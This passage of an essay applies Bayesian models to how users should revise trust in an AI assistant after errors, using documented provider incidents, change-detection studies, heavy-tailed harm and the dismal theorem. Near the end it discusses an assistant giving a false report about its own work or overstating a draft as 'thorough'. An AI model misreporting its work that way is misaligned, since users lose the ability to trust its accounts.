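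One error can sharply reduce trust even without a separate faulty type. In the framework that Wilson and colleagues use, the data fall into epochs, and the system draws a new setting from the same prior at the start of each. The learner assigns probabilities to possible values of the *run length*, the number of trials since the last change, which grows by one at each trial or drops back to zero. With the uniform prior from the first section, a 1 per cent hazard rate, and a new error rate drawn from that prior at each shift, an error after 99 correct answers raises the expected error rate from about 2 to about 27 per cent. Without shifts, it rose from 0.99 to 1.96 per cent. The assumption is harsh, since an assistant that has just changed would on average get half its answers wrong. Still, the example shows that a smooth prior limits the loss of trust to one percentage point only if the error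 rate never changes.

### The rule psychologists use

Researchers who study learning in changing environments usually write the update as a rule for predicting a number. The learner makes a prediction, sees the outcome, and moves the prediction some fraction of the way towards it. That fraction is the weight on the new outcome, which psychologists call the learning rate. Jepma, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, used a version that approximates the Bayesian answer:

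weight = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Ω is the *change-point probability*, the chance that the process has changed since the previous trial, given the outcome just seen. τ is the *relative uncertainty*, the share of the learner's uncertainty about the next outcome that comes from not knowing the current average rather than from ordinary noise. If a change is certain, the weight is 1 and the learner discards the old record. If a change is ruled out, the weight is τ, which shrinks as observations accumulate.

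In their task, participants predicted where on a line from 0 to 300 the next missile from space would land. Landing points scattered around a target with a standard deviation of 10 in some blocks and 25 in others, and the target jumped to a new place on about 8 per cent of trials. The model calculates Ω by comparing the probability of the outcome after a jump, when every place on the line is equally likely, with its probability without a jump, weighting the two by the hazard rate.

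Suppose the scatter is 10, the learner predicts 100, and τ is 0.10, which corresponds to about nine observations since the last jump. The next three missiles land at 108, 180 and 174.

| Outcome | Prediction before | Ω | τ | Weight on the outcome | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 100.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 100.9 |
| 180 | 100.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 180.0 |
| 174 | 180.0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 177.0 |

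The first miss is well within ordinary scatter, so the prediction hardly moves. The second miss is about 79 units, which is so improbable without a jump that the learner discards the old prediction. The third miss is smaller than the first but gets almost five times the weight, because the learner now has only one observation of the new target.

For intermediate misses, the weight depends heavily on the hazard rate. If the first missile had landed at 130, Ω would have been 0.31 and the weight 0.37. If jumps had occurred only once in 1,000 trials, the same miss would have received a weight of 0.10, barely different from that of an ordinary observation. The rule also assumes that a very surprising outcome signals a lasting change. Where extreme outcomes can be one-off accidents, the learner should sometimes ignore them, as the next section explains.

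A change is harder to detect from right and wrong answers than from landing points. Foucault and Meyniel point out that a single yes-or-no outcome usually carries much less information about a probability than a measurement carries about an average, so one outcome is not enough to tell a change from chance. In their task the hidden probability always lay between 0.1 and 0.9, so no outcome could be more than nine times as probable under one value as under another. The firm's error has a likelihood ratio of 200. After the error on trial 1,000, the firm moves its expected error rate 17 per cent of the way to 1, whereas a learner with the uniform prior and no allowance for shifts would move 0.1 per cent of the way. One wrong answer can therefore cause a large update, as the missile at 180 does, but only when wrong answers were very rare before and would be common after a change.

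### What changes in a deployed AI system

An AI assistant's behavior depends on more than its model. In 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model was a static file, identical on tens of thousands of servers that all ran the same software. He said the company saw no way for it to drift. That argument holds as long as the software and servers stay the same, but they changed in 2025.

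According to Anthropic's status-page report *Model output quality* (2025), one bug degraded a small percentage of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model from 5 August to 4 September, and its effect grew from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the company eventually identified three faults. A routing error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. Misconfigured servers of one type corrupted output, and a hidden flaw in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

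The Decoder reported that by late August developers were sharing examples of Claude's weaker work and speculating that Anthropic had quietly changed its models or was throttling them. They were right that something had changed, though Anthropic denied ever lowering quality on purpose. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to the passage of the company's postmortem that Willison quotes.

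In 2026 the cause was in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the programming tool to three changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. The remaining change, on 26 March, is the most similar to the firm's copy with no recovery. Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. In a session that had worked well, the model became forgetful after the break and stayed that way until the session ended.

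That bug also shows that a shift can come from the user. Someone who never left a session idle for an hour would not have encountered it, but could have the first time they did. A firm that starts sending its assistant contracts instead of emails, or questions in a second language, may find an error rate it could not have predicted from its record, even though the supplier has changed nothing.

Other shifts come from people with access to the system. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. They also list changes a provider could make without telling anyone, including fine-tuning a model, replacing it with a cheaper compressed version, and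 using lighter models when traffic is heavy.

In few of these shifts would one error be as strong evidence of a change as it is in the firm's case. When Anthropic later tested the instruction to be brief with a wider set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3 per cent drop. Suppose that meant 13 failures in 100 tasks instead of 10. An error would then be only 1.3 times as probable after the shift as before it, and a user who gave the shift a 5 per cent chance would raise that to 6.4 per cent after one error. The expected error rate would hardly change. Anthropic writes that the early reports were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, as one would expect from a shift this small. The routing error at its worst hour was closer to the firm's faulty copy if most misrouted requests went wrong, but Anthropic doesn't report how many did.

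### Can a hazard rate excuse anything?

Someone defending a user's sharp loss of trust can always find a hazard rate that justifies it, as long as the user's expected error rate stays below the faulty system's. In the table above, an expected error rate of 2 per cent implies a belief that shifts happen once in 10,000 trials, 10 per cent implies once in 1,000, and 18 per cent implies once in 100. Jepma and colleagues fixed the hazard rate at the true rate of jumps to estimate Ω and τ on each trial, but note that one can instead fit it to each person's predictions, to capture differences in how often people expect change. A researcher who did this with users of an AI system could redescribe every overreaction as a belief in frequent shifts.

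The belief has other consequences that can be checked. A user who assumes a 1 per cent hazard rate should never have become very confident, because the error rate they expect stays near 1.1 per cent even after a long clean record. If they said before the error that the assistant was 99.9 per cent reliable, a 1 per cent hazard rate cannot justify the drop in their trust. They should also regain trust quickly, within a few dozen correct answers.

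The clean record is evidence about how often shifts happen. If they came once in 100 trials, a firm would have about one chance in 62,000 of seeing 999 correct answers in a row, whereas with one shift in 10,000 trials the chance would be 32 per cent. Suppose a firm began undecided between these two rates. After 99 correct answers and then an error, it would put the probability that the copy is faulty at 75 per cent and expect an error rate of 15 per cent, but if the error came after 999 correct answers, the probability would be only 9 per cent. The earlier result, that an error on trial 1,000 counts as much as one on trial 1, therefore holds only if the firm has good outside grounds for the 1 per cent figure and keeps to it despite the record.

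There is some outside evidence of how often hosted models change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which programs send requests to a hosted model, at ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for a single token (a word or part of one) in reply, and compared the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens. They counted 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from none at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years to 2.2 a year at Fireworks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output text. The method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. A public changelog confirmed one of them: Together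 AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

The hazard rate per trial is the yearly rate of change divided by the number of times a person uses the system in a year. At 0.86 changes a year, a person who asks 86 questions a year faces the 1 per cent hazard rate of the example. For someone who asks one question a day, the rate is 0.24 per cent, and if every change is as bad as the firm's, an error after a long clean record leaves a 71 per cent probability that the system is faulty. For someone who asks 20 questions a day, the rate is about 1 in 8,500 and the probability is 11 per cent. Occasional users have more reason than heavy users to react sharply to a single mistake, because the system has had more time to change since they last saw it work.

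These figures are rough, with errors in both directions. The monitoring method can detect a single step of extra training, so many of the changes it finds probably do users no harm. If only one change in ten were harmful, the daily user's 71 per cent would fall to 19. But this kind of monitoring would have missed all three of the programming tool's faults in 2026, because they did not affect Anthropic's endpoints. Evidence that a model changed also doesn't always show that the change was silent. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted substantially over several months, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that the versions compared were explicitly different.

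An update log is more useful than an average rate, because the hazard rate may not be constant. Suppose a supplier publishes the date of every update, the system does not change between updates, and, judging by past incidents, one update in twenty makes it as faulty as the firm's faulty copies. Each update then returns the user to the first day of the fixed-type model, with a 5 per cent chance of a faulty system, and the earlier record is no longer evidence that the system works. If the first answer after an update is wrong, the probability that the system is faulty is 91 per cent, but if the error follows 20 correct answers since the update, the probability is 11 per cent. Few users have such a log. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about the suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes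 regularly.

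## Heavy-tailed errors: severity, noise and priors

So far, we have counted every error as one failure, whatever damage it did, and assumed the user knew for certain that it happened. These simplifications matter when extreme cases are possible. Under a normal distribution, extreme cases are rare enough to ignore. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme cases falls more slowly than under an exponential or normal distribution, and a single case can then outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

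Error severity, observation noise and the user's prior over error rates may each be heavy-tailed. If severity is, a few errors do most of the damage. If the noise is, a bizarre result is sometimes a fluke with no bearing on the system. The prior may be heavy-tailed if the user expects a good system but leaves some room for a very bad one. A heavy tail in severity or in the prior can justify a large change of mind after one case, whereas a heavy tail in the noise is a reason to discount that case.

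### How much harm the next error could do

Suppose a firm measures the harm of each error, L, in multiples of the smallest harm an error can do, so that L is at least 1. If the smallest mistakes cost $10 of staff time, an error with a harm of 100 costs $1,000. The *Pareto distribution* is the standard heavy-tailed model for such a quantity. Under it, the chance that an error's harm exceeds x is

P(L > x) = x^(−α)

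The *tail index*, α, measures how quickly large harms become rare. With an index of 3, one error in a thousand causes harm above 10 and one in a million causes harm above 100. With an index of 1, the figures are one in ten and one in a hundred.

The firm doesn't know the index. A Gamma distribution with parameters a = 6 and b = 2 describes a firm that expects an index of about 3 and is 95 per cent sure that it lies between 1.1 and 5.8. The parameters work like the pseudocounts of the Beta distribution. The firm reasons as if it had already seen six errors whose harms had logarithms adding up to 2, which is about what six errors of 1.4 each would give. A new error with harm x adds one to a and ln x to b. Averaging x^(−α) over everything the firm still thinks possible gives

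P(L > x) = (b/(b + ln x))^a

Before any error, the chance that the next one exceeds 100 is (2/6.605)^6, or about 1 in 1,300. If the first error then has a harm of 100, a rises to 7 and b to 6.605. The firm now expects a tail index of about 1.06, and the chance that the next error exceeds 100 rises to (6.605/11.210)^7, or about 1 in 41.

| Harm of the first error | Chance that the next error exceeds 100 |
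|---|---|
| None seen yet | 0.08% |
| 1.4 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% |

A small first error should make the firm slightly less worried about a disaster, because it is what a light-tailed system would produce. Counting right and wrong answers can't distinguish a light-tailed system from a heavy-tailed one, because the count leaves out the size of each error.

Correct answers do not affect the estimate of how bad the assistant's errors are. They are evidence only of how often it errs, so the long record that protected it in the independent-trial model does not protect it here. Suppose that, after 99 correct answers, it quotes a customer a wrong price and the firm loses $1,000. With the uniform prior from the first section, its estimated reliability falls by one percentage point, from 99 to 98 per cent. But the chance that the next answer does more than $1,000 of damage,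 which is the expected error rate times the chance that an error is that bad, rises from about 1 in 131,000 to about 1 in 2,100. The firm should therefore give almost the same answer as before about how often the assistant is right, but change its answer about whether to let it quote prices unattended.

The firm's uncertainty about the tail index matters more here than the heavy tail itself. A firm that knew the index was 1 would expect one error in a hundred to be this bad, and would learn nothing from seeing one. A firm with the same expected index of 3 but ten times the evidence behind it (a = 60, b = 20) would put the chance of an error above 100 at 4 in a million before seeing one and at fewer than 30 in a million afterwards. So a sharp update makes sense for someone who has seen few errors. Most users of a reliable system are in that position, because a low error rate gives them few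 chances to learn what its errors are like.

### How minor errors repair the estimate

After the error with a harm of 100, each minor error lowers the estimated chance of another that severe. If every later error has a harm of 1.4, the chance returns to its starting value after 14 of them. At one error per 100 answers, that takes about 1,400 answers, compared with the 100 correct answers that restored estimated reliability in the independent-trial model.

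Even then, the severe error counts. Without it, 14 minor errors would have brought the chance down to 0.003 per cent, and the firm's estimate is still some 27 times that.

The recovery also assumes that minor and severe errors come from one distribution with one index, which may be false. If an assistant sometimes misspells names and once sent a payment to the wrong account, further misspellings are poor evidence about payments. A firm that thinks the two kinds of error have different causes should leave the minor ones out of its estimate, which will then hardly recover until the firm has seen many payments go through correctly.

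### Beliefs after a financial crisis

Economists have used similar reasoning to explain why the American economy stayed weak long after the 2008 financial crisis. *The Tail that Wags the Economy* (Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, 2015) models people who do not know how often large shocks occur and re-estimate the frequency every year from past data, as an econometrician would. The shocks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so these people suspect neither a hidden failure mode nor a regime shift.

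Their method is a *kernel density estimate*, a smoothed histogram. It places a narrow bell curve over each past observation and averages the curves, so the shape of the tail comes from the data. The main series is a yearly measure of "capital quality", which tracks changes in the economic value of the country's existing buildings and equipment. A value of 0.90 means that they lost a tenth of their value. With data from 1950 to 2007, the estimated chance of a year below 0.90 was almost zero. With 2008 and 2009 included, it was about 2.5 per cent.

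To see how long this would last, Kozlowski and colleagues simulated many 30-year futures drawn from the 2009 estimate and re-estimated the distribution at the end of each. The average belief in 2039 was very close to the 2009 belief. Some of that persistence comes from occasional crises in the simulated futures. But when they drew the futures from the 2007 estimate, so that crises practically never happened, the predicted path of output over 30 years was almost the same.

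With sixty yearly observations, each carries a sixtieth of the probability. After 30 more quiet years, each carries a ninetieth, so the extreme year has lost only a third of its weight. The quiet years reduce the weight of the crisis, but they are not evidence against it in the way that 14 minor errors were evidence against a heavy tail. Veldkamp (2019) explains in *Beliefs, Tail Risk, and Secular Stagnation* that a new observation in a kernel estimate adds probability only near itself, while in a model with a few parameters, like the Pareto, an ordinary observation can move a parameter that governs the whole tail. Veldkamp adds that ten years without another crisis are consistent with one every 50 years.

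Most of the effect would not have occurred if people had assumed a normal distribution. Its tail depends only on the mean and variance, which every observation helps to estimate, so beliefs about extreme events change often but by little. When Kozlowski and colleagues doubled the length of the record and added a second crisis of the same size to represent the Great Depression, the long-run effect of the 2009 shock became only slightly smaller. Even that reduction almost disappeared when people gave each year 1 per cent less weight than the year after it.

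In the full model, these beliefs lower long-run output by 10.6 per cent, while actual output per head in 2014 was about 12 per cent below its earlier trend. A change of 2.5 percentage points in the probability of a bad year can have such a large effect because firms in the model carry debt, and lenders care a great deal about bad years. Without debt, the model's output falls by 4.4 per cent. This match does not prove that people reasoned this way. Stock option prices did imply a lasting rise in the perceived risk of a crash, about as large as the model predicts, but Kozlowski and colleagues concede that the patterns in credit and share prices do not distinguish their explanation from others.

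### When the surprising case should count for less

The update rule for missiles in the previous section treated every very surprising outcome as a sign of lasting change. A user who knows that freak results happen should sometimes treat such an outcome as a one-off instead.

Suppose an assistant estimates delivery dates, and a user wants to know its typical bias, θ, in days. From experience, the user expects θ to be within about a day of 0. Today the assistant is wrong by 10 days. Either its bias is much larger than the user thought, or something unusual happened to this one delivery.

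Under Bayes' rule, the response to a surprising error depends on how heavy the prior's tails are relative to the noise's. The *Cauchy distribution* is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails are so heavy that a value 10 units from the centre is merely unusual. *Bayesian surprise* (2017) compares two learners who see the same surprising number. One has a normal prior for θ and expects Cauchy noise, and the other has a Cauchy prior and expects normal noise. For the delivery that was 10 days out, their beliefs about θ peak in very different places.

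| Prior for the bias | Noise in a single delivery | Most probable bias after an error of 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.2 days |
| Normal | Normal | 5 days |
| Cauchy | Normal | 9.8 days |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | Two equal peaks, at 0.1 and 9.9 days |

The learner with Cauchy noise keeps the old opinion and treats the delivery as an accident. The learner with the Cauchy prior gives up the old opinion almost entirely. With two normal distributions, the answer is 5 days, which neither the user's experience nor the delivery supports. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, calls this kind of compromise undesirable for that reason. With two Cauchy distributions, the user should think the assistant is either fine or badly biased, and wait for the next delivery.

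Statisticians worked out the general rule in the 1970s. According to Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, Bruno de Finetti noticed in 1961 that heavy tails change how Bayesian inference treats outliers, and Dennis Lindley described the effect in 1968. Dawid (1973) then proved conditions on the prior and the noise under which an outlier has no effect on the learner's belief once it is far enough away. O'Hagan (1979) gave alternative conditions that are easier to check. Roughly, when two sources of information conflict, the conclusion follows the one with the lighter tail. This makes sense because someone who assigns heavy-tailed noise to their observations has already accepted that any one of them may be wildly misleading.

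O'Hagan later measured tail weight by what he called *credence*, the power at which a density falls far from its centre. It is 2 for the Cauchy distribution, 5 for a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom, and infinite for the normal. When sources conflict, the posterior follows the one with the higher credence, and the credences of observations that agree are added together. If the noise is Cauchy, a user whose prior has a credence of 5 should therefore set aside one or two extreme deliveries (credences of 2 and 4) but not three (6), provided the errors are large enough and agree. A normal prior takes many more errors to override. In the delivery example, the most probable bias is still only 2.7 days after ten errors of 10 days in a row, and 9.5 days after twelve.

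A similar discount applies to yes-or-no judgements, even though they have no tail. In the earlier example, a firm thinks 5 per cent of copies are faulty, and an error on the first trial raises the probability that its own copy is faulty to 91 per cent. This assumed that an answer marked wrong really was wrong. If one correct answer in 100 looks wrong because the checker misread it or relied on an outdated reference, the likelihood ratio of an apparent error falls from 200 to 19, and the probability of a faulty copy rises only to 50 per cent. A user's own checking mistakes matter more when the assistant's real errors are rarer.

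Even when noise is heavy-tailed, a huge error can still justify some loss of trust. Dawid's result concerns a *location*, such as the average bias. Andrade and O'Hagan prove that when the unknown is a *scale*, such as the typical size of errors, the learner only partly rejects an outlier. Suppose a user expects a typical size of 1, with a Gamma prior whose parameters are both 4, and thinks that single errors scatter around the typical size with a tail index of 2. As the next error grows, the user's estimate of the typical size should approach 1.5 and go no higher. With the same prior but thin-tailed, exponential scatter, an error of 10,000 would move the estimate to about 50.

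In that example the user knows the tail index but is unsure of the scale. The firm with the $1,000 error was unsure of the index, so its reaction has no such ceiling, and a larger error should make it believe in a heavier tail. Two people can therefore agree that errors have a heavy tail, but the one still learning how heavy it is should react much more strongly to the same disaster than the one who thinks they know.

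The same extreme case can be noise for one purpose and evidence for another. Gagnon and Wang (2024), in *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science*, study which characteristics of a policy make insurance claims larger. In simulated data with 20 claims, they moved one claim further and further from the rest and showed that it could pull the usual estimates arbitrarily far. They replace the usual model with one that has heavier tails, so that an extreme claim has less effect on the estimates. This is right for their question, but an insurer also has to pay the extreme claim, so it would be unwise to leave it out when deciding how much money to keep in reserve. Likewise, a user may reasonably treat one disastrous answer as weak evidence of an assistant's usual quality but strong evidence of how much harm it could do them.

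### A prior that leaves room for a very bad system

A single observation overrode the Cauchy prior. Something similar happens with error rates, although a rate cannot exceed 1, so its tail ends there.

Suppose a user thinks the assistant's error rate is at least 1 in 10,000 and probably not much more, but gives some probability to far higher rates. If the density falls with the square of the rate, there is about a 1 in 100 chance that the rate is above 1 per cent, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is above 10 per cent. The expected error rate is then 0.09 per cent. A Beta(1, 1085) prior has the same expected error rate but puts almost no probability on rates above 1 per cent.

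If the first answer is wrong, the second user's expected error rate doubles to 0.18 per cent, while the first user's rises to 10.9 per cent. The first user thought rates as high as one in ten were very improbable, but an error is so much more likely at those rates that a single one makes them plausible. Neither user believes in a separate faulty type of system. The tail of the first user's prior has the same effect as the 50 faulty copies did, without requiring the user to specify a faulty system's error rate.

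This reaction also fades as the record grows. After ten correct answers, an error raises the first user's expected error rate from 0.06 to 1.4 per cent. After 99, an error raises it from 0.04 to 0.24 per cent, nearly a sixfold rise but only a fifth of a percentage point. The correct answers have already removed the tail, just as they ruled out the faulty copies. If the trials are independent, a heavy-tailed prior can therefore justify a sharp loss of trust in a new system but not in one with a long record. This conclusion doesn't extend to severity, because the record contains so little evidence about it.

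### Infinite expected losses and the dismal theorem

The severity model has an awkward feature. Under the Gamma prior, the harm that the firm should expect from its next error is infinite.

The Pareto distribution has an average of α/(α − 1) when the index is above 1 and no finite average otherwise. The firm gives a 1.7 per cent chance to an index below 1, which is enough to make its expected harm infinite. After the error of 100, that chance is 49 per cent. Ruling out indices below 1 would not help, because the average grows without limit as the index approaches 1 from above. More generally, the chance that an error's harm exceeds e^u is (b/(b + u))^a. This falls like a power of u while the harm grows exponentially in u, so the expected harm is infinite for any finite a and b. Minor errors increase a, which delays the point where the exponential growth dominates, but no finite number of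 them can make the expectation finite.

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) finds the same competition between falling probability and growing harm in climate policy, and calls the result the *dismal theorem*. The theorem concerns how much people today should give up to secure one more unit of consumption in the distant future. If the logarithm of future consumption has a normal distribution with a known spread, a textbook formula gives a finite amount. But nobody knows the spread, and someone who estimates it from a finite number of observations, starting from a standard prior that favours no particular scale, ends up with a Student distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a heavy tail. As disasters get worse, their probability then falls only like a power, while the value of an extra unit of consumption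 rises exponentially, so the amount people should give up is infinite.

Weitzman knew that economists would reject an infinite answer, so he built into the theorem a floor under consumption, below which people die. The floor depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, a common rough figure for a single human life, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1 per cent. Under the theorem, the sum people should give up grows without limit as that value rises, however much data there is. Cutting off the tail gives a finite number, but it depends mostly on where the cut is.

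The firm faces the same difficulty. If insurance, a contract or bankruptcy caps its loss on any single error, its expected harm per error is finite.

| Most the firm can lose on one error | Expected harm of the next error, before any error | After one error of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 | 46 |
| 1 million | 9 | 600 |
| 1 billion | 650 | 66,000 |

The most prominent critic of the theorem was William Nordhaus, whose own models of climate economics Weitzman was challenging. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) accepts that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem's conditions exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) offers a test of how much a tail matters. For example, a planner could work out how far from a fault line people should be allowed to build,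 first considering earthquakes that come once in 100 years, then once in 1,000 years, then rarer ones still. Usually the best distance soon settles. The tail has *weak dominance* if the distance settles slowly, and *strong dominance* if it keeps growing forever, in which case there is no best policy.

By this test, expected harm in the severity model has strong dominance, because the numbers in the table never converge. Nordhaus also shows that a heavy tail alone is not enough. In his simplified version, consumption has a Pareto tail near zero, and expected welfare stays finite unless the tail is very heavy or people are extremely averse to risk. Similarly, in the firm's case, the expected harm of an error is only 1.5 if the index is known to be 3. If the firm had good reason to rule out every index below 1.5, the expected harm of an error would never exceed 3, whatever errors the firm had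 seen.

Another objection is that the theorem's standard utility function makes the loss from zero consumption infinite. Nordhaus points out that a society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. People do not behave like this, and it is hard to argue that they should. He therefore proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also found that the tail of historical collapses in consumption was not heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

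In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman concedes some technical points, such as how to combine 22 studies of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. But he notes that Nordhaus uses the same utility function in his own models, so if it gives absurd results in extreme cases, those models also depend on a choice that nobody can defend for such cases. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that the basic ideas mattered far more to him than the particular math. I think the part of his argument that survives is that a finite answer can still be arbitrary, and the infinity only makes this hard to overlook.

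Nordhaus's most useful point for a user of AI is that the theorem doesn't include policy choices, so an infinite expected loss doesn't show which action is better. If the expected loss from the assistant's errors is infinite, the expected loss from the errors of the clerk who would replace it may be too, and comparing the two gives no answer. A disaster that no available choice would prevent, such as an asteroid too large to deflect, makes no difference to the decision, however bad it is.

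An infinite expected harm cannot justify a sudden loss of trust, because the firm's expected harm was already infinite before the assistant's first error and the error didn't raise it. The error did change the probability of each size of loss, and how much that matters depends on how much the firm can lose. If its losses are capped at 100, an error of 100 raises the expected harm of the next error fourfold. With a cap of 10,000 the rise is about eighteenfold, and with a cap of 1 million it is more than sixtyfold. Two firms with the same assistant, record and prior should therefore react differently to the same mistake if only one of them has a limit on its losses.

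## Which errors carry enough information, and how far distrust should spread

An error can stand out because it did harm, but people may also remember a harmless one because it was absurd, embarrassing or easy to picture. An error's *vividness* (how striking it is) can differ widely from its *diagnosticity* (its likelihood ratio in favour of a hidden failure mode).

In the example of the 1,000 firms, all errors were treated alike, and any error multiplied the odds that a copy was faulty by 200. Suppose instead that half of a sound copy's errors are typing slips, so that it makes a slip in one answer in 2,000 and gives a wrong fact in another one in 2,000. The corrupt reference file in a faulty copy doesn't affect spelling, so a faulty copy makes slips as often as a sound one, and the rest of its 20 per cent error rate consists of wrong facts.

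A slip in a firm's first answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of a faulty copy stays at 5 per cent. A wrong fact has a ratio of 399, which raises the probability to 95 per cent. The 91 per cent in the earlier example averages over these two cases. It is roughly right for a wrong fact but far too high for a slip.

How noticeable an error is doesn't affect this calculation. If an assistant misspells the chief executive's name on the cover of the annual report, everyone at the firm will hear about it, but the error is not evidence about the reference file. An error is diagnostic only if some faulty kind of system makes it much more often than a sound one does. Rarity isn't enough, because a strange mistake that both kinds make once in a million answers has a likelihood ratio of 1.

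A small error that looks like a typo can also be strong evidence of a hidden fault. Language models rarely garble a word when they run correctly, but a misconfigured server, like some of Anthropic's in 2025, can corrupt their output. If garbled words appear in one answer in a million from a sound server and one in 1,000 from a misconfigured one, a single garbled word multiplies the odds that the server is misconfigured by 1,000, which makes it stronger evidence than most factual errors.

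Some evidence suggests that people can ignore probability altogether when a risk is vivid. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) asked people what they would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The amount did not change when the risk was ten times larger. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its chance was 1 or 100 per cent. A user who reasoned this way about an assistant would react identically to expected error rates of 2 and 20 per cent.

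### Accidents as signals

Public reactions to accidents look less foolish when we consider what each accident reveals. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, makes this argument. It criticises the common practice of calculating an accident's impact on society from the number of people it kills.

The leading example used by Slovic and his colleagues was Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. The accident killed nobody at the time, so a formula based on deaths would rate it below a fatal car crash. But it led to stricter regulation, stronger public opposition and large costs for the whole nuclear industry. They explained the difference by treating the accident as a signal, which suggested that reactors were less well understood and controlled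 than people had thought and that worse accidents might follow.

The same reasoning works in odds. Suppose the industry claims one such accident in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), and its critics say one in 1,000. An accident is 20 times more probable if the critics are right. After one accident, however many people it killed, someone who had given the critics a 10 per cent chance should give them 69 per cent, and should expect an accident every 1,400 reactor-years instead of every 6,900.

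Slovic and his colleagues tested whether people think this way by having 21 women rate ten hypothetical accidents that differed in how many people they killed and how much they revealed about the hazard. A bus skidding on ice reveals little, even if it kills many people, because everyone knows buses sometimes skid. The women's worry and demand for action followed how much an accident revealed more closely than how many people it killed.

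The study was small and used imagined events. The women also rated for themselves how informative each accident was, a limit that a larger sample would not remove. Their worry was consistent with those ratings, but the ratings could be mistaken, since a vivid accident may simply feel informative. The study is good evidence that people don't judge accidents by the number of deaths alone, but it can't show that they estimate likelihood ratios well.

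### Lies and blunders

Psychologists who study impressions of people have a similar account. People usually give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour, and John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued in the late 1980s that this is because bad behaviour is often better evidence of what kind of person someone is. They also argued that whether it is better evidence depends on the trait being judged.

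A dishonest act is stronger evidence about a person's honesty than an honest act is. Suppose an honest colleague conceals one mistake in 50 and a dishonest one conceals one in three. Concealing a mistake then has a likelihood ratio of about 17 in favour of "dishonest". Admitting a mistake has a ratio of only about 1.5 in favour of "honest", because the dishonest colleague also admits most mistakes.

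When judging ability, by contrast, a success on a very hard problem is stronger evidence than an error on an easy one. If a strong mathematician gets an easy sum wrong 5% of the time and a weak one 25% of the time, an error is evidence of weak ability with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the strong one solves a very hard problem on half of all attempts and the weak one on one attempt in 1,000, a single solution is evidence of strong ability with a likelihood ratio of 500.

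If this account carries over to AI, a blunder should reduce trust in an assistant less than a false report about its own work, even when the blunder looks sillier. By the same reasoning, solving one hard problem should count for more than missing several easy ones. This second inference assumes that ability at one task predicts ability at others, as it roughly does in people, so it is weaker for a system whose skills are uneven.

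One dishonest act can be strong evidence that someone is dishonest, but small lapses are weaker evidence. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* cites an experiment by Trafimow and Schneider in which a single dishonest act led most people to call the actor dishonest. The paper itself is about moderate behaviour, and argues that people more readily expect a moral person to act badly now and then than they expect an immoral person to act well. Suppose people think that an honest person shades the truth four times in ten and a dishonest person eight times in ten. Shading the truth is then twice as likely from a dishonest person, while telling it plainly is three times as likely from an honest one, so the good act is more informative. An assistant that calls an adequate draft "thorough" therefore gives its user only weak evidence that it is dishonest.

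### An invented legal citation

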